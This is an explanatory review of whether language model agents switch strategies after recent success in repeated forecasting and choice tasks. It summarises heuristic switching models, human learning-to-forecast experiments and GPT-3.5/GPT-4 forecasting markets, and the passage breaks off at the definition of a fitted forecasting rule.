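# Do language model agents switch strategies based on recent success in repeated tasks?

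## What it means for an agent to switch strategy in a repeated task

A language model agent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that a program calls repeatedly to act in a task, with the past rounds supplied as text in its prompt. The tasks are ones that people also do repeatedly, such as forecasting a price, trading shares, choosing between gambles or bargaining with the same partner. People who do these tasks for long tend to use a heuristic, a simple fixed rule that turns past observations into a forecast or a choice, such as "the next price will be the same as the last one." They often switch from a rule that has done badly to one that has done better. Economists describe this with heuristic switching models, in which rules with smaller recent errors gain users from one period to the next. The question here is whether language model agents switch in the same way.

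A language model agent might plausibly switch strategies based on recent success, because it learned from text that people wrote and experimenters usually tell it to maximise its earnings and show it how it is doing. But only the text given to the model changes between rounds, so it might also continue the pattern in that text, including its own past choices, without weighing what those choices earned. Many simulations can't test this because they fix each agent's strategy. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that builders of simulated stock markets typically make each agent permanently either a fundamental trader, who trades on an estimate of what a share is worth, or a technical trader, who trades on price patterns. Even when an agent is free to change, a new forecast or choice is weak evidence of a new strategy.

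### How the agent receives its history

Unlike a person in a fifty-round experiment, a language model does not remember earlier rounds. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, and each call starts with only the prompt. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, call the models stateless for this reason. During the task, the agent can learn only from the history, earnings and earlier reasoning that the program writes into the prompt.

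*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes a procedure typical of forecasting experiments. Six agents (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, queried in March and April 2024) forecast one price for 50 rounds. In each round, the program sends every agent the instructions, the past prices, that agent's own past forecasts and its total earnings so far. The agent replies with 30 to 50 words of reasoning and a forecast. The program then computes the new price from the average of the six forecasts, adds a little noise and calculates each agent's earnings.

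Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the agent's behaviour in round *t* as π<sub>θ</sub>(· | *q*, *C<sub>t</sub>*), a distribution over replies given the task description *q* and the accumulated history *C<sub>t</sub>*. The weights θ stay fixed, while *C<sub>t</sub>* grows every round. Strictly speaking, the agent is therefore one fixed function from prompts to replies and cannot switch strategies. So "rule" here means a simple recipe that describes the agent's choices over a stretch of rounds, and strategy switching is the replacement of one such recipe by another.

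Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues define memory as the number of earlier messages that the experimenters' program feeds back to the agent. With memory 1, the agent sees its reply from the previous round, including its reasoning; with memory 3, it sees its last three replies. The prompt always includes the prices and the agent's own forecasts, so an agent with little memory loses its earlier reasoning but keeps all the data. That loss could matter a good deal, because a past reply such as "I am following the upward trend" is the only place where the agent's rule is recorded in words. Without that reply, the agent has to work out a rule again each round, though it may well arrive at the same one because its weights haven't changed. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) includes an agent that reviews its last three rounds and writes a new plan, which is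 included in its later prompts. Other researchers use "memory" to mean the data themselves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), the models see only a rolling window of ten past choices.

Temperature sets how random a model's replies are. Near 0, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. At 1, two calls with an identical prompt can easily produce different forecasts. Some newer models no longer offer the setting. One model accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message a user quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Experimenters cannot turn down the randomness of such models, so they have to measure it.

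The history can also be presented to the agent in different ways. Goodyear and colleagues distinguish three choices: whether the agent sees everyone's actions or only its own, whether it sees its payoffs or its regret (how much more the best action would have earned), and whether it gets the full transcript or a summary. Combining these choices gives eight versions of the same game. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) presents the same history as sentences or as a table, with or without summary statistics such as the average payoff per round. Including the average saves a lot of arithmetic for an agent that might compare strategies by their results.

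### Four kinds of change that look alike

An agent that forecasts by trend following expects the latest price change to continue. Suppose its forecast is the last price plus 0.4 times the last change, a coefficient that Anufriev and Hommes class as weak trend following in *Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes*. After prices of 60, 62 and 65, the last change is +3, so the agent forecasts 65 + 0.4 × 3 = 66.2. The price then falls to 63, a change of −2, so the agent forecasts 63 + 0.4 × (−2) = 62.2. The agent used the same rule both times, but someone who saw only the forecasts could mistake its change from predicting a rise to predicting a fall, right after a large error, for a switch in strategy.

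In choice tasks, an agent can change its choice without changing its strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, means repeating a choice after a good outcome and changing it after a bad one. A player who follows this rule responds to recent outcomes and moves to another option after every loss, but never changes the rule itself. The share of losses after which an agent changes its choice therefore does not measure strategy switching.

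Suppose instead that the agent keeps its formula but lowers the coefficient from 0.4 to 0.3 after the miss, so it forecasts 62.4. Anufriev, Hommes and Makarewicz (2015), in *Simple Forecasting Heuristics that Make us Smart*, modeled human forecasters this way. Their simulated forecasters all use the same linear formula, and each tunes its two parameters with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that creates new candidates from the more successful old ones. Past success changes the parameters but not the form of the rule. The line between tuning and switching is partly a convention. Anufriev and Hommes give weak and strong trend following separate names because a simulated market of weak trend followers settles down, while one of strong trend followers swings more and more widely. A sudden jump from 0.4 to 1.3 should probably count as a switch, even though the formula has the same form.

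By contrast, when poor payoffs trigger a switch, the agent compares rules by their recent results, finds that trend following has done poorly, and adopts a different rule, such as "the next price equals the last price". It then forecasts 63. Heuristic switching models describe this behaviour. A counterpart in psychology is strategy-selection learning, a theory that *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* cites for how feedback leads people to favour some heuristics over others.

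Finally, the agent may switch strategy because it has formed a new belief about how the environment works or what the other players will do. For example, it may calculate from the expected dividends and the interest rate that the asset's fundamental price is 60, and so forecast a fall towards 60. In a game it may use opponent modelling, which means predicting the other player's next move from past moves and responding to the prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) treats the step from observations to beliefs and the step from beliefs to actions as separate links, so an agent can form a correct belief about its opponent and still fail to act on it. An agent can switch because of a new belief without first receiving a bad payoff. A player that is earning good payoffs from cooperation can foresee that its partner will defect in the last round, and defect first. The room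 for such reasoning depends on the task. Anufriev and colleagues see little room for belief-based learning in their forecasting experiments, because the instructions do not spell out the payoffs or the structure of the game. There is plenty of room in a two-player game with its payoff table printed in the prompt.

So the same fall in price can lead to a forecast of 62.2, 62.4, 63 or something nearer 60. These forecasts are close enough that, at a high temperature, random variation alone could make them hard to tell apart. Different reasoning can also produce the same forecast. A forecast of 63 is equally consistent with an agent that scored its rules and picked the best one and with an agent that thinks the market has gone quiet.

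### Foregone payoffs

To switch to a better rule based on its results, an agent needs some idea of what that rule would have earned. The amount an unused option or rule would have earned is called its foregone payoff.

In price forecasting the agent can work this out for every rule it can think of, because the past prices are all there. The human experiment that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues adapted pays 1,300 points for a perfect forecast and deducts 1300/49 times the squared error, down to a minimum of zero, so a miss of 7 or more earns nothing. Applied to the example, the scheme gives these results:

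| Prices seen | Next price | Trend rule (0.4): forecast | Points | Last-price rule: forecast | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 62 | 65 | 62.8 | 1,172 | 62 | 1,061 |
| 60, 62, 65 | 63 | 66.2 | 1,028 | 65 | 1,194 |

After the rise to 65 the trend rule is ahead. After the fall the last-price rule leads over the two rounds together, by 2,255 points to 2,200, and the agent can discover this without ever having used it. Anufriev and Hommes score rules in the same spirit. A rule's score is minus its latest squared error plus a fraction η of its previous score, whether or not anybody followed it. With η = 0 only the last round counts. (They call η memory as well, which has nothing to do with the number of replies in a prompt.)

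The calculation is slightly wrong because the agent's own forecast affects the price. In the positive feedback version of this market, where higher forecasts raise the realised price, a one-point change in one agent's forecast moves the price by 20/21 × 1/6, or about 0.16. Had the agent forecast 65 instead of 66.2, the price would have been 0.19 lower, which hardly matters. But if all six agents had made the same change at once, the price would have fallen by 1.14, and the table would no longer give a reliable estimate of what switching would have earned.

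In many choice tasks, the agent sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The prompts in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, for example, report only the reward and penalty from the deck the agent picked. Computer scientists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, as opposed to full feedback, which covers every option. Feedback on regret falls in between, because the agent learns how far it fell short of the best action but not what each action would have paid. In games, an agent with the payoff table in its prompt can look up what its other actions would have paid. One experiment in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) leaves the table out, so agents see everybody's actions but have to infer what those actions pay from their own noisy results.

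An agent may know what the strategies it did not choose would have yielded and still not use that information. Camerer and Ho's learning model in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* represents this use with a parameter, δ, the weight a learner puts on the payoffs of strategies it did not choose. If the chosen strategy yielded 4 and the other would have yielded 10, a learner with δ = 0 gives the other strategy no credit, one with δ = 0.5 credits it with 5, and one with δ = 1 credits it with the full 10. Learning with δ = 1 amounts to learning from beliefs about how the opponent plays.

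How to interpret an agent that doesn't switch depends on the feedback it gets. With full feedback, an agent that keeps a losing rule does so despite evidence that another rule works better. With bandit feedback, the agent can see that its option has earned low rewards but not whether another would earn more, so staying for a while can be reasonable.

### Telling the kinds apart

An agent usually learns how well it did and something about the task at the same time. A large forecast error, for example, means a poor payoff but also gives information about the market, so an agent that changes strategy afterwards may be responding to either. Researchers can put the same language model agent through the same history twice with one detail changed, which is impossible with people.

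Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who claims an agent acted *because of* its history should pause the task partway, change only the history the agent sees, let it continue, and compare the results. Kwon and colleagues' design closely fits the question of success, though their tasks are programming and a text-based science environment. They keep the agent's past attempts fixed and show the rewards in four versions: true, flipped (the best attempt gets the lowest score), random, or absent. An agent that responds to success should behave differently under true and flipped rewards. They also run a version in which every condition shares one fixed set of past attempts, because in an ordinary run the agent's histories diverge after the first differing choice, and the conditions then differ in more than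 the reward. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) used an earlier variant that sets all rewards to zero. This differs slightly from hiding them, since an agent may interpret the zeros as repeated failures.

A replay with an altered history needs a control replay with nothing altered. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) includes two unedited runs in each comparison because its model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. To show an effect, the altered history has to change behaviour by more than the unedited runs differ from each other.

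Price forecasting is poorly suited to this test. The prompts of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues show earnings only as a running total, next to the complete lists of prices and forecasts, so the agent could still work out every error it had made if an experimenter doubled or deleted the total. It would work better to alter the agent's past forecasts so that its rule seems to have done well or badly in the same market, but this also changes which rule the agent seems to have been using. Choice tasks with unknown payoffs are much cleaner, because nothing else in the prompt contradicts an edited payoff.

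Changing the environment mid-run gives a different kind of evidence. In the reversal task of *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior* (2026), one option is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the two swap without warning, on average every 20 trials. An agent that gradually adjusts its estimates should shift slowly to the newly better option, while one that switches should move abruptly. Each run has to be checked separately, because an average over many abrupt switches at different times looks like a gradual shift. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) uses a version in which the correct option is always rewarded and the other never is. A single missed reward then proves that the options have swapped, so win-stay, lose-shift is the best possible rule, and an immediate change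 of choice is just what that fixed rule would produce. At 70/30, the same rule abandons the better option after 30% of the trials on which the agent chooses it, even though the options haven't swapped. An agent that stays after a single loss but leaves after several is not following that rule. An experimenter can also announce the swap in advance. An agent that acts on beliefs can then change before it has any losses, whereas one that reacts only to rewards has to wait for the losses.

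The remaining method is to fit rival learning models to the choices and see which predicts them best. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, insist that the rivals have a real chance of being right. Here they should include habit, a tendency to repeat recent choices whatever they earned, because a habitual agent that happened to start on the good option would look like a successful learner. Wilson and Collins also advise simulating every model on the planned task first, since some experiments cannot distinguish the models however much data they yield. In forecasting tasks, researchers commonly estimate one set of coefficients per agent from most of a run, so an agent that followed trends strongly in one half and not at all in the other can look like a steady, moderate trend follower. To detect the switch, researchers need to estimate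 the rule separately for different parts of the run.

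## How people switch forecasting rules

Much of what economists know about how people switch forecasting rules comes from laboratory markets at the University of Amsterdam, which Cars Hommes, Joep Sonnemans, Jan Tuinstra and Henk van de Velden reported in two papers, in 2005 and 2008. In these learning-to-forecast experiments, participants only predict prices. A computer trades on their predictions, and those trades set the price. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave their language model agents a closely related task, so the human results are a good baseline for comparison.

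### The Amsterdam markets

Each market had six participants and ran for 50 periods. Each participant advised an imaginary pension fund, which could hold a safe asset paying 5% interest per period or a share paying an uncertain dividend that averaged 3. The higher an adviser's forecast, the more shares the computer bought for the fund. It then set the price at

*p<sub>t</sub>* = (average forecast of *p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + 3 + ε<sub>*t*</sub>) / 1.05

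where ε<sub>*t*</sub> is a small random shock. Today's price depends on what people expect tomorrow's price to be, so participants had to forecast two periods ahead. In period 9, for example, they knew the prices up to period 8 and forecast the price in period 10.

The fundamental price is 3/0.05 = 60. If all six participants forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60, apart from the shock. If they all keep forecasting 70, the price stays at about 69.5, so each forecast is off by only about half a point. A shared mistake is therefore nearly self-fulfilling, and the price has little tendency to return to 60.

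Participants knew the interest rate and the average dividend, so they could have calculated the fundamental price. They also knew that higher forecasts raised demand. They didn't know the price equation or how many others were forecasting, and they never saw anyone else's forecasts. A perfect forecast earned 50 cents, and pay fell with the squared error, as in the scheme described earlier.

Ten of the fourteen markets in the 2005 paper also had robot traders, which always forecast the fundamental price. In three of these ten markets, the average dividend was 2, so the fundamental price was 40. The robots' weight in the market grew as the price moved away from the fundamental price, but it never passed 25%. The six markets in the 2008 paper had no robots or random shocks, and participants could forecast prices up to 1,000, up from the earlier limit of 100.

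*Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) describes seven markets with robots and a fundamental price of 60. If everyone had forecast the fundamental price, the price would have stayed between about 59 and 61. Instead, two markets converged slowly towards 60, two oscillated to the end with roughly constant swings, and two had large early swings that gradually died down. The seventh settled somewhat below 60 until a participant who had been forecasting about 55 entered 5.25, presumably meaning 55.25, and the price dropped. Without robots, only one market in four converged, and in one of the others the price came close to both 100 and 0.

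The higher forecasting limit produced large bubbles in five of the six markets, as the plots in Anufriev and Hommes's *Online Appendix for Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes* show. In one, the price rose for more than 25 periods, almost to 1,000, and then crashed nearly to zero. Each market had only six traders, but Hommes (2025) reports similar results in *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics* from a later asset-pricing experiment with groups of about 100.

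Within each market, forecasts were scattered at first and then converged, although the participants could not communicate. Prices followed quite different patterns across markets with the same instructions and the same random shocks. No single forecasting rule explains these differences, because a market in which everyone uses the same rule tends to produce one kind of price pattern.

### The heuristic switching model

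In 1997, before any of these experiments, William Brock and Cars Hommes published a possible explanation. They imagined producers who decide how much to make one period before selling it and choose between two ways of forecasting the price. Producers can assume the last price will recur, which is free, or work out the correct price, which requires costly information. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018), in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*, explain the resulting cycle. When the price is stable, both methods forecast about equally well, so producers choose the free one. Once nearly everyone uses it, the price starts to swing and the free forecasts become very inaccurate. Producers then pay for the better method, which stabilizes the price, and the cycle begins again.

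To apply this idea to the Amsterdam data, Anufriev and Hommes needed a set of rules that people use. Hommes and his co-authors had already estimated a linear forecasting rule for each of the 84 participants in the 2005 experiment, using the last 40 periods. For 63 of them, the forecast depended only on the last price, the last price change and the participant's own previous forecast. Anufriev and Hommes chose four rules typical of these estimates. The last column of the table shows what each rule forecasts after prices of 60, 62 and 65 if the previous forecast was 62.

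| Rule | Forecast | After 60, 62, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × own previous forecast | 63.95 |
| Weak trend following | last price + 0.4 × last change | 66.2 |
| Strong trend following | last price + 1.3 × last change | 68.9 |
| Anchoring and adjustment | midpoint of last price and average past price, + last change | 66.7 |

If everyone used the adaptive rule, the price would move smoothly to 60. Anchoring and adjustment would produce slow swings, which small random shocks keep from fading. It is the only one of the four rules that can predict a reversal after a strong trend. If the price has reached 80, the past average is 60 and the last change was +2, the anchoring forecast is 70 + 2 = 72, while both trend rules forecast a further rise.

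Written as a formula, the score described earlier is, for each rule *h*:

*u*<sub>*h*,*t*−1</sub> = −(*p*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − forecast<sub>*h*,*t*−1</sub>)² + η *u*<sub>*h*,*t*−2</sub>

The share of the population using the rule then changes as follows:

*n*<sub>*h*,*t*</sub> = δ *n*<sub>*h*,*t*−1</sub> + (1 − δ) exp(β *u*<sub>*h*,*t*−1</sub>) / *Z*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

*Z* is the sum of the exponential terms over all the rules, which makes the shares add up to 1. The model has three parameters:

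- η is memory. At the benchmark value of 0.7, an error from five periods ago still counts about 17% as much as the latest one.
- δ is inertia, the share of people who keep their rule in a given period however it has performed. At the benchmark value of 0.9, an average person reconsiders only about five times in 50 periods. (Camerer and Ho's δ, the weight on foregone payoffs, is a different quantity.)
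- β is the intensity of choice, with a benchmark value of 0.4. At β = 0, those who reconsider spread themselves evenly over the rules. As β grows without limit, all of them pick the rule with the best score.

Suppose half the population uses each of two rules, neither rule has an earlier score, and their forecasts miss by 2 and by 1, giving scores of −4 and −1. With β = 0.4, the exponential terms are exp(−1.6) = 0.20 and exp(−0.4) = 0.67, so people who reconsider choose the better rule with probability 0.67/0.87, or about 77%. Without inertia, its share would jump from 50% to 77% in one period. With δ = 0.9, the new share is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 77%, or only about 53%. If the same two errors recurred every period, the better rule would take nine periods to reach 77%. At the benchmark values, people switch slowly even when one rule is plainly doing better.

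β is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the score. Had the two errors been 0.2 and 0.1, the better rule would still be twice as accurate, but with β = 0.4 it would attract only 50.3% of those reconsidering. So we can't simply apply a β estimated in a volatile market to a calm one, or one estimated from human participants paid in cents to language model agents scored in points.

In these markets, a rule's success also depends on how many people use it. Trend followers create trends, which make trend following accurate, and adaptive forecasters keep the price calm, which makes adaptive forecasting accurate. A small early difference between two groups can therefore grow until they settle on different rules. Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolution of market heuristics*, showed this by running the model for 50 periods, varying only the starting prices and the starting share of each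 rule. The price converged in some runs, kept oscillating in others, and showed dampened oscillation in the rest. However, they chose the starting shares to match the early trend in each human market, and began the dampened case with 66% strong trend followers. The runs therefore don't explain why one group of people started with so many more trend followers than another.

### How well the model fits

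In a more demanding test, all four rules start at 25% and the model predicts each price from the actual prices before it. Anufriev and Hommes ran this test on all 20 markets, and the table gives the mean squared error for five of them. The fixed mixture keeps each of the same four rules at 25% throughout. "Fitted" means that Anufriev and Hommes chose the β, η and δ that minimized the error in that market.

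| Market | Fundamental price | Best single rule | Fixed mixture | Switching, benchmark | Switching, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | 10.82 | 0.04 (adaptive) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lasting oscillation | 9.32 | 0.66 (anchoring) | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Dampened oscillation | 300.99 | 66.26 (anchoring) | 67.66 | 41.34 | 35.35 |
| No robots | 571.59 | 159.24 (anchoring) | 141.08 | 85.51 | 76.44 |
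| Forecasts up to 1,000 | 138,314 | 2,909 (strong trend) | 7,460 | 2,931 | 2,815 |

Forecasting the fundamental price is very inaccurate, so the rational benchmark fails to describe these markets. In 13 of the 20 markets, the switching model with benchmark values beats all four of its rules and the rule "same as the last price". In the other seven, at least one of these five rules does slightly or clearly better. Those seven include both of the slowly converging markets, where almost any sensible rule is accurate. The comparison gives the single rules the benefit of hindsight, because the best one differs between markets and nobody could have named it in advance.

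The fixed mixture is the most informative comparison because it differs from the benchmark switching model only in keeping the shares constant. The switching model has the smaller error in all 20 markets, often by a third or more. These include the six markets of 2008, which are a somewhat cleaner test because the rules came from the 2005 participants. Forecasting in these markets therefore did shift over time towards rules that had recently been accurate.

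The shifts can be large. In the market with lasting oscillations, the model's share of anchoring and adjustment rises above 80% after 40 periods. In the dampened market, strong trend following leads for about 20 periods but fails to predict the first turning point. Anchoring and adjustment then overtakes it, and the adaptive rule, which was the worst until period 30, ends in the lead as the price stabilizes.

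Anufriev and Hommes also fitted the switching model to the first 43 periods and forecast the last seven. They compared it with a standard statistical model that predicts the price from a fixed combination of the last two prices. In a market whose oscillations grew towards the end, the statistical model was off by as much as 44 points, while the switching model was off by no more than about 5 with benchmark values and by up to 10 with fitted values. The larger error with fitted values suggests that some of the fitting had captured noise. Forecasts several periods ahead can still be badly wrong when the model's oscillations fall out of step with the real ones. In one market without robots, the switching model with benchmark values was off by 52 points and the statistical model by 85.

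The evidence for the exact benchmark values is much weaker than the evidence that people switch rules. Anufriev and Hommes found 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 by trial and error. When they fitted the parameters separately to each market, δ ranged from 0 to 0.95, with a median of about 0.77, and β ranged from 0.07 to 10, the highest value they allowed. They conclude that either inertia or memory must be high to explain the data. People may rarely reconsider their rule, or they may reconsider often but judge each rule by a long record. Both make the population slow to change, and they are hard to distinguish from prices alone. An inertia of 90% is therefore a convenient reference point for language model agents, but not a precise estimate of human behavior.

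### Whether individuals switch

The model describes a population, and Anufriev and Hommes fitted it to prices. Six people can only split into sixths, so a share of 53% isn't a head count. The share could equally describe six people who each blend two rules and gradually change the blend.

Anufriev and Hommes looked for switching directly by plotting five participants' forecasts against the prices they had just seen. One participant extrapolated price changes at first, then repeated the last price from period 6 onward. Another in the same market used an adaptive rule throughout. A third began by forecasting exactly 60, found that the price was well below that because the others expected lower prices, and changed to trend following after four periods.

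A fourth participant, in one of the markets with lasting oscillations, repeated the last price until period 24 and then began to follow trends, but went back to the last-price rule for one to three periods whenever a turn seemed due. The first switch fits the model well, since repeating the last price does badly in an oscillating market. The later switches look more like anticipation, because they came when the participant expected a turn rather than after a run of bad forecasts.

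The fifth participant extrapolated strongly in a market with dampened oscillations, made very large errors at the turning points, and so earned little. Even so, this person switched to something like an adaptive rule only in the last four periods. The heuristic switching model allows for such behavior through inertia, but at δ = 0.9 the chance of never reconsidering in 40 periods is below 2%. People probably differ in how readily they give up a rule, and using one δ for everybody obscures this difference. The five participants were picked as illustrations, so they can't establish how common each type is.

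In a rival account, the model of Anufriev, Hommes and Makarewicz described earlier, forecasters don't switch between different kinds of rule. Each forecaster only tunes the parameters of one formula. In the version Hommes reviews, every forecaster has 20 parameter settings and checks how well each would have predicted the latest price. Hommes shows that both this model and the heuristic switching model fit the sixteen markets that Te Bao and colleagues ran in 2012. The simulated forecasters learned to extrapolate with a coefficient of about 0.9 in the eight markets where higher forecasts raised the price, and not to extrapolate at all in the eight where higher forecasts lowered it. The latter result is consistent with the stable prices that Heemeijer and colleagues found under negative feedback in 2009. In both models, recent forecasting success changes what people do, but the models differ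 on whether people jump between rules or gradually adjust one.

Another experiment Hommes reviews, from 2007, suggests that people as a group don't stay with a rule whose errors are predictable. Participants forecast prices for a market of producers like the one Brock and Hommes had imagined. In one version, if everyone had forecast that the last price would repeat, the price would have alternated between high and low, making every forecast predictably wrong. Prices in the human markets instead fluctuated irregularly around the equilibrium, with no pattern from one period to the next that a forecaster could have exploited. Participants may have abandoned the last-price rule or never used it much.

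### Experiments that observe the switches

Researchers have to infer both the rules and the switches from the forecasting data. Anufriev, Bao and Tuinstra (2016), in *Microfoundations for Switching Behavior in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, therefore designed an experiment in which they could see every switch. In each of 40 periods, 91 students in Amsterdam chose one of two, three or four investment funds, earned its return, and then saw what all the funds had returned. They repeated this for another 40 periods with a different set of funds. The researchers had generated the returns beforehand, so the students' choices did not affect them. In one set, the returns of the two funds were the profits that two forecasting rules had earned in a simulation of Brock and Hommes's market. One rule gave correct forecasts for a fee, and the other used the last price as its forecast and was free.

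Participants switched often, and past returns explained much of their switching. With two or three funds and no cyclical pattern in returns, the exponential formula from the heuristic switching model described the choices well once each fund had its own constant in the exponent. The constants were needed because people favoured some funds even when past returns were equal, which Anufriev and colleagues call a predisposition effect. Where returns moved in cycles, the formula also had to include returns from further back, which suggests that participants recognised and exploited the cycles rather than simply favouring whatever did best last time.

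The intensity of choice was higher in the sets where past returns were a better guide to future ones. Participants chose the better of the two disguised forecasting rules 83% of the time. With two funds whose returns were pure noise, they picked the better one 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

*Fee structure, return chasing and mutual fund choice* (Anufriev, Bao and colleagues, 2015) reports a further experiment on fund choice, in which past returns strongly influenced participants even though they knew that future returns were independent of past ones. The published version, *Fee structure and mutual fund choice* (Anufriev, Bao and colleagues, 2019), reports that participants tended to ignore small recurring fees and judged funds by their returns before fees. It also reports that a large one-off charge for entering a fund locked participants into it. Some inertia in human data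 may therefore come from the cost of moving rather than from habit or inattention.

In all these fund experiments the returns came from outside. In a forecasting market, by contrast, people's choices affect how well each rule works. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra put this feedback into their 2018 experiment. Groups of ten repeatedly chose between option A, which stands for a costly rule that stabilises the market, and option B, a cheap rule that destabilises it. A hidden variable *x*, which stands for the gap between the price and its fundamental value, changed every period:

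*x<sub>t</sub>* = 2.1 × (share choosing B) × *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + a small shock

When more than about 48% of the group chose B, *x* grew, and A's payoff rose with *x*² while B's fell. In the high-cost version, A paid 1 and B paid 9 at *x* = 0, and A paid more than B only when *x* exceeded about 2.8. In the low-cost version, A paid 4.95 and B paid 5.05 at *x* = 0, so a small rise in *x* made A pay more. Participants saw the past payoffs of both options but not *x*.

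The low-cost markets were stable. The high-cost markets began with the booms and crashes that the heuristic switching model predicts, but these faded over the 40 periods. The estimated intensity of choice was positive in every group, so people tended to favor the better-paid option. However, it was only about 0.12 in the high-cost markets, compared with 5.71 in the low-cost ones. Anufriev and colleagues conclude that people become less sensitive to payoff differences when their environment is less stable.

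Part of that gap may only reflect the size of the payoffs. At *x* = 0, B leads by 8 points in the high-cost version and by 0.1 in the low-cost version. Without predisposition, the two estimates imply that B attracts 72% of choices in the high-cost version and 64% in the low-cost one. So people seem to have reacted almost as strongly to a lead of 0.1 points as to one of 8, as if they judged each lead relative to the differences they were used to. Whether or not this explains the gap, a model with one fixed β for all environments does not describe people accurately.

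Both experiments give more direct evidence of individual switching than the price data do, but they also have limits. As with win-stay, lose-shift, a participant who always picks last period's best fund changes funds often without changing rules. The estimates also describe whole groups, so an average β could come from people who all respond mildly or from a mix of people who switch readily and people who never switch.

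### The human benchmark

If language model agents switch forecasting rules as people do, their behaviour in comparable experiments should have these features:

- A simple formula using the last price, the last price change and the agent's own previous forecast describes most agents' forecasts, as it did for 63 of 84 people.
- Forecasts within a market draw together, while markets with identical instructions can settle into different price patterns.
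- Rules with smaller recent errors gain users, so a model with moving shares predicts prices better than the same rules in fixed shares.
- The better rule takes over across several periods rather than in one.
- Agents differ in how readily they change, and some keep a rule through large losses.
- Agents respond more strongly to past payoffs when these predict future payoffs, and still respond somewhat when they know that past payoffs predict nothing.
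- Agents favour some options even when past payoffs are equal.

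## Forecasting markets made up of copies of one language model

The most direct way to compare language model agents with these human forecasters is to fill all six places in a laboratory market with copies of one model. The copies get the same instructions, but each is given its own past forecasts, and randomness in the replies makes them diverge. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did this in spring 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

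### Positive and negative feedback

They adapted an experiment that Heemeijer, Hommes, Sonnemans and Tuinstra published in 2009. Participants forecast one period ahead instead of two. In some markets they advised traders, who buy more when they expect a higher price, so higher forecasts raised the price (positive feedback):

*p<sub>t</sub>* = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + ε<sub>*t*</sub>

In the others they advised importers, who bring in more of a product when they expect a high price and so push the price down (negative feedback):

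*p<sub>t</sub>* = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + ε<sub>*t*</sub>

The random shock ε has a standard deviation of 0.5. Both equations give a price of 60 when everyone forecasts 60. If all six participants instead forecast 70, the price under positive feedback (as in the Amsterdam asset markets) is about 69.5, and each of them earns 1,294 of the possible 1,300 points. Under negative feedback, the price is about 50.5 and they all earn nothing. Forecasters therefore have a strong reason to change strategy in the early rounds under negative feedback, and almost none under positive feedback.

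The instructions explained in words which way forecasts moved the price, but didn't give the equations. They also left out any dividend or interest rate, so participants couldn't calculate the price of 60, unlike those in the earlier asset markets. The language model agents got nearly the same instructions. The table compares the outcomes, using the runs with memory 3 and temperature 1 for the two models.

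| Forecasters | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People | Large swings, which continue to the end in some markets | Price settles at 60 within about 10 periods |
| GPT-3.5 | Large but slower swings, no convergence | About 25 periods |
| GPT-4 | Price settles quickly, slightly above 60 | 10 to 15 periods |

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested every combination of three memory settings (1, 3 and 5 past replies) and three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Memory mattered more than temperature. GPT-4 markets converged under both kinds of feedback when agents remembered 3 or 5 replies, but under neither when they remembered only 1. This seems odd at first, because the agents that remembered 1 reply lacked only their older reasoning.

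One possible explanation is that the agents learn, since an agent that can reread several rounds of its own reasoning may notice that the reasoning failed. But inertia could have the same effect. Suppose all the agents in a negative feedback market forecast that the next price will equal the last one. The price then alternates above and below 60, and each period's gap from 60 is 20/21 of the previous one, so 61% of the original gap remains after ten periods. If the agents instead put 90% of the weight on the last price and 10% on their own previous forecast, only 6% remains. Including several old replies in the prompt could keep each new forecast closer to the old ones, which would stabilize the price even if no agent considered which rule had worked.

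### The estimated rules

To compare the agents' rules with people's, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted one formula to each forecaster:

forecast<sub>*t*</sub> = α<sub>1</sub> *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> forecast<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>2</sub>) × 60 + β (*p*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *p*<sub>*t*−2</sub>)

Here α<sub>1</sub> is the weight on the last price, α<sub>2</sub> is the weight on the forecaster's own previous forecast, and β measures trend following. This β is unrelated to the intensity of choice. They call a forecaster naive if α<sub>1</sub> = 1 and the other coefficients are zero, and obstinate if α<sub>2</sub> = 1 and the others are zero.

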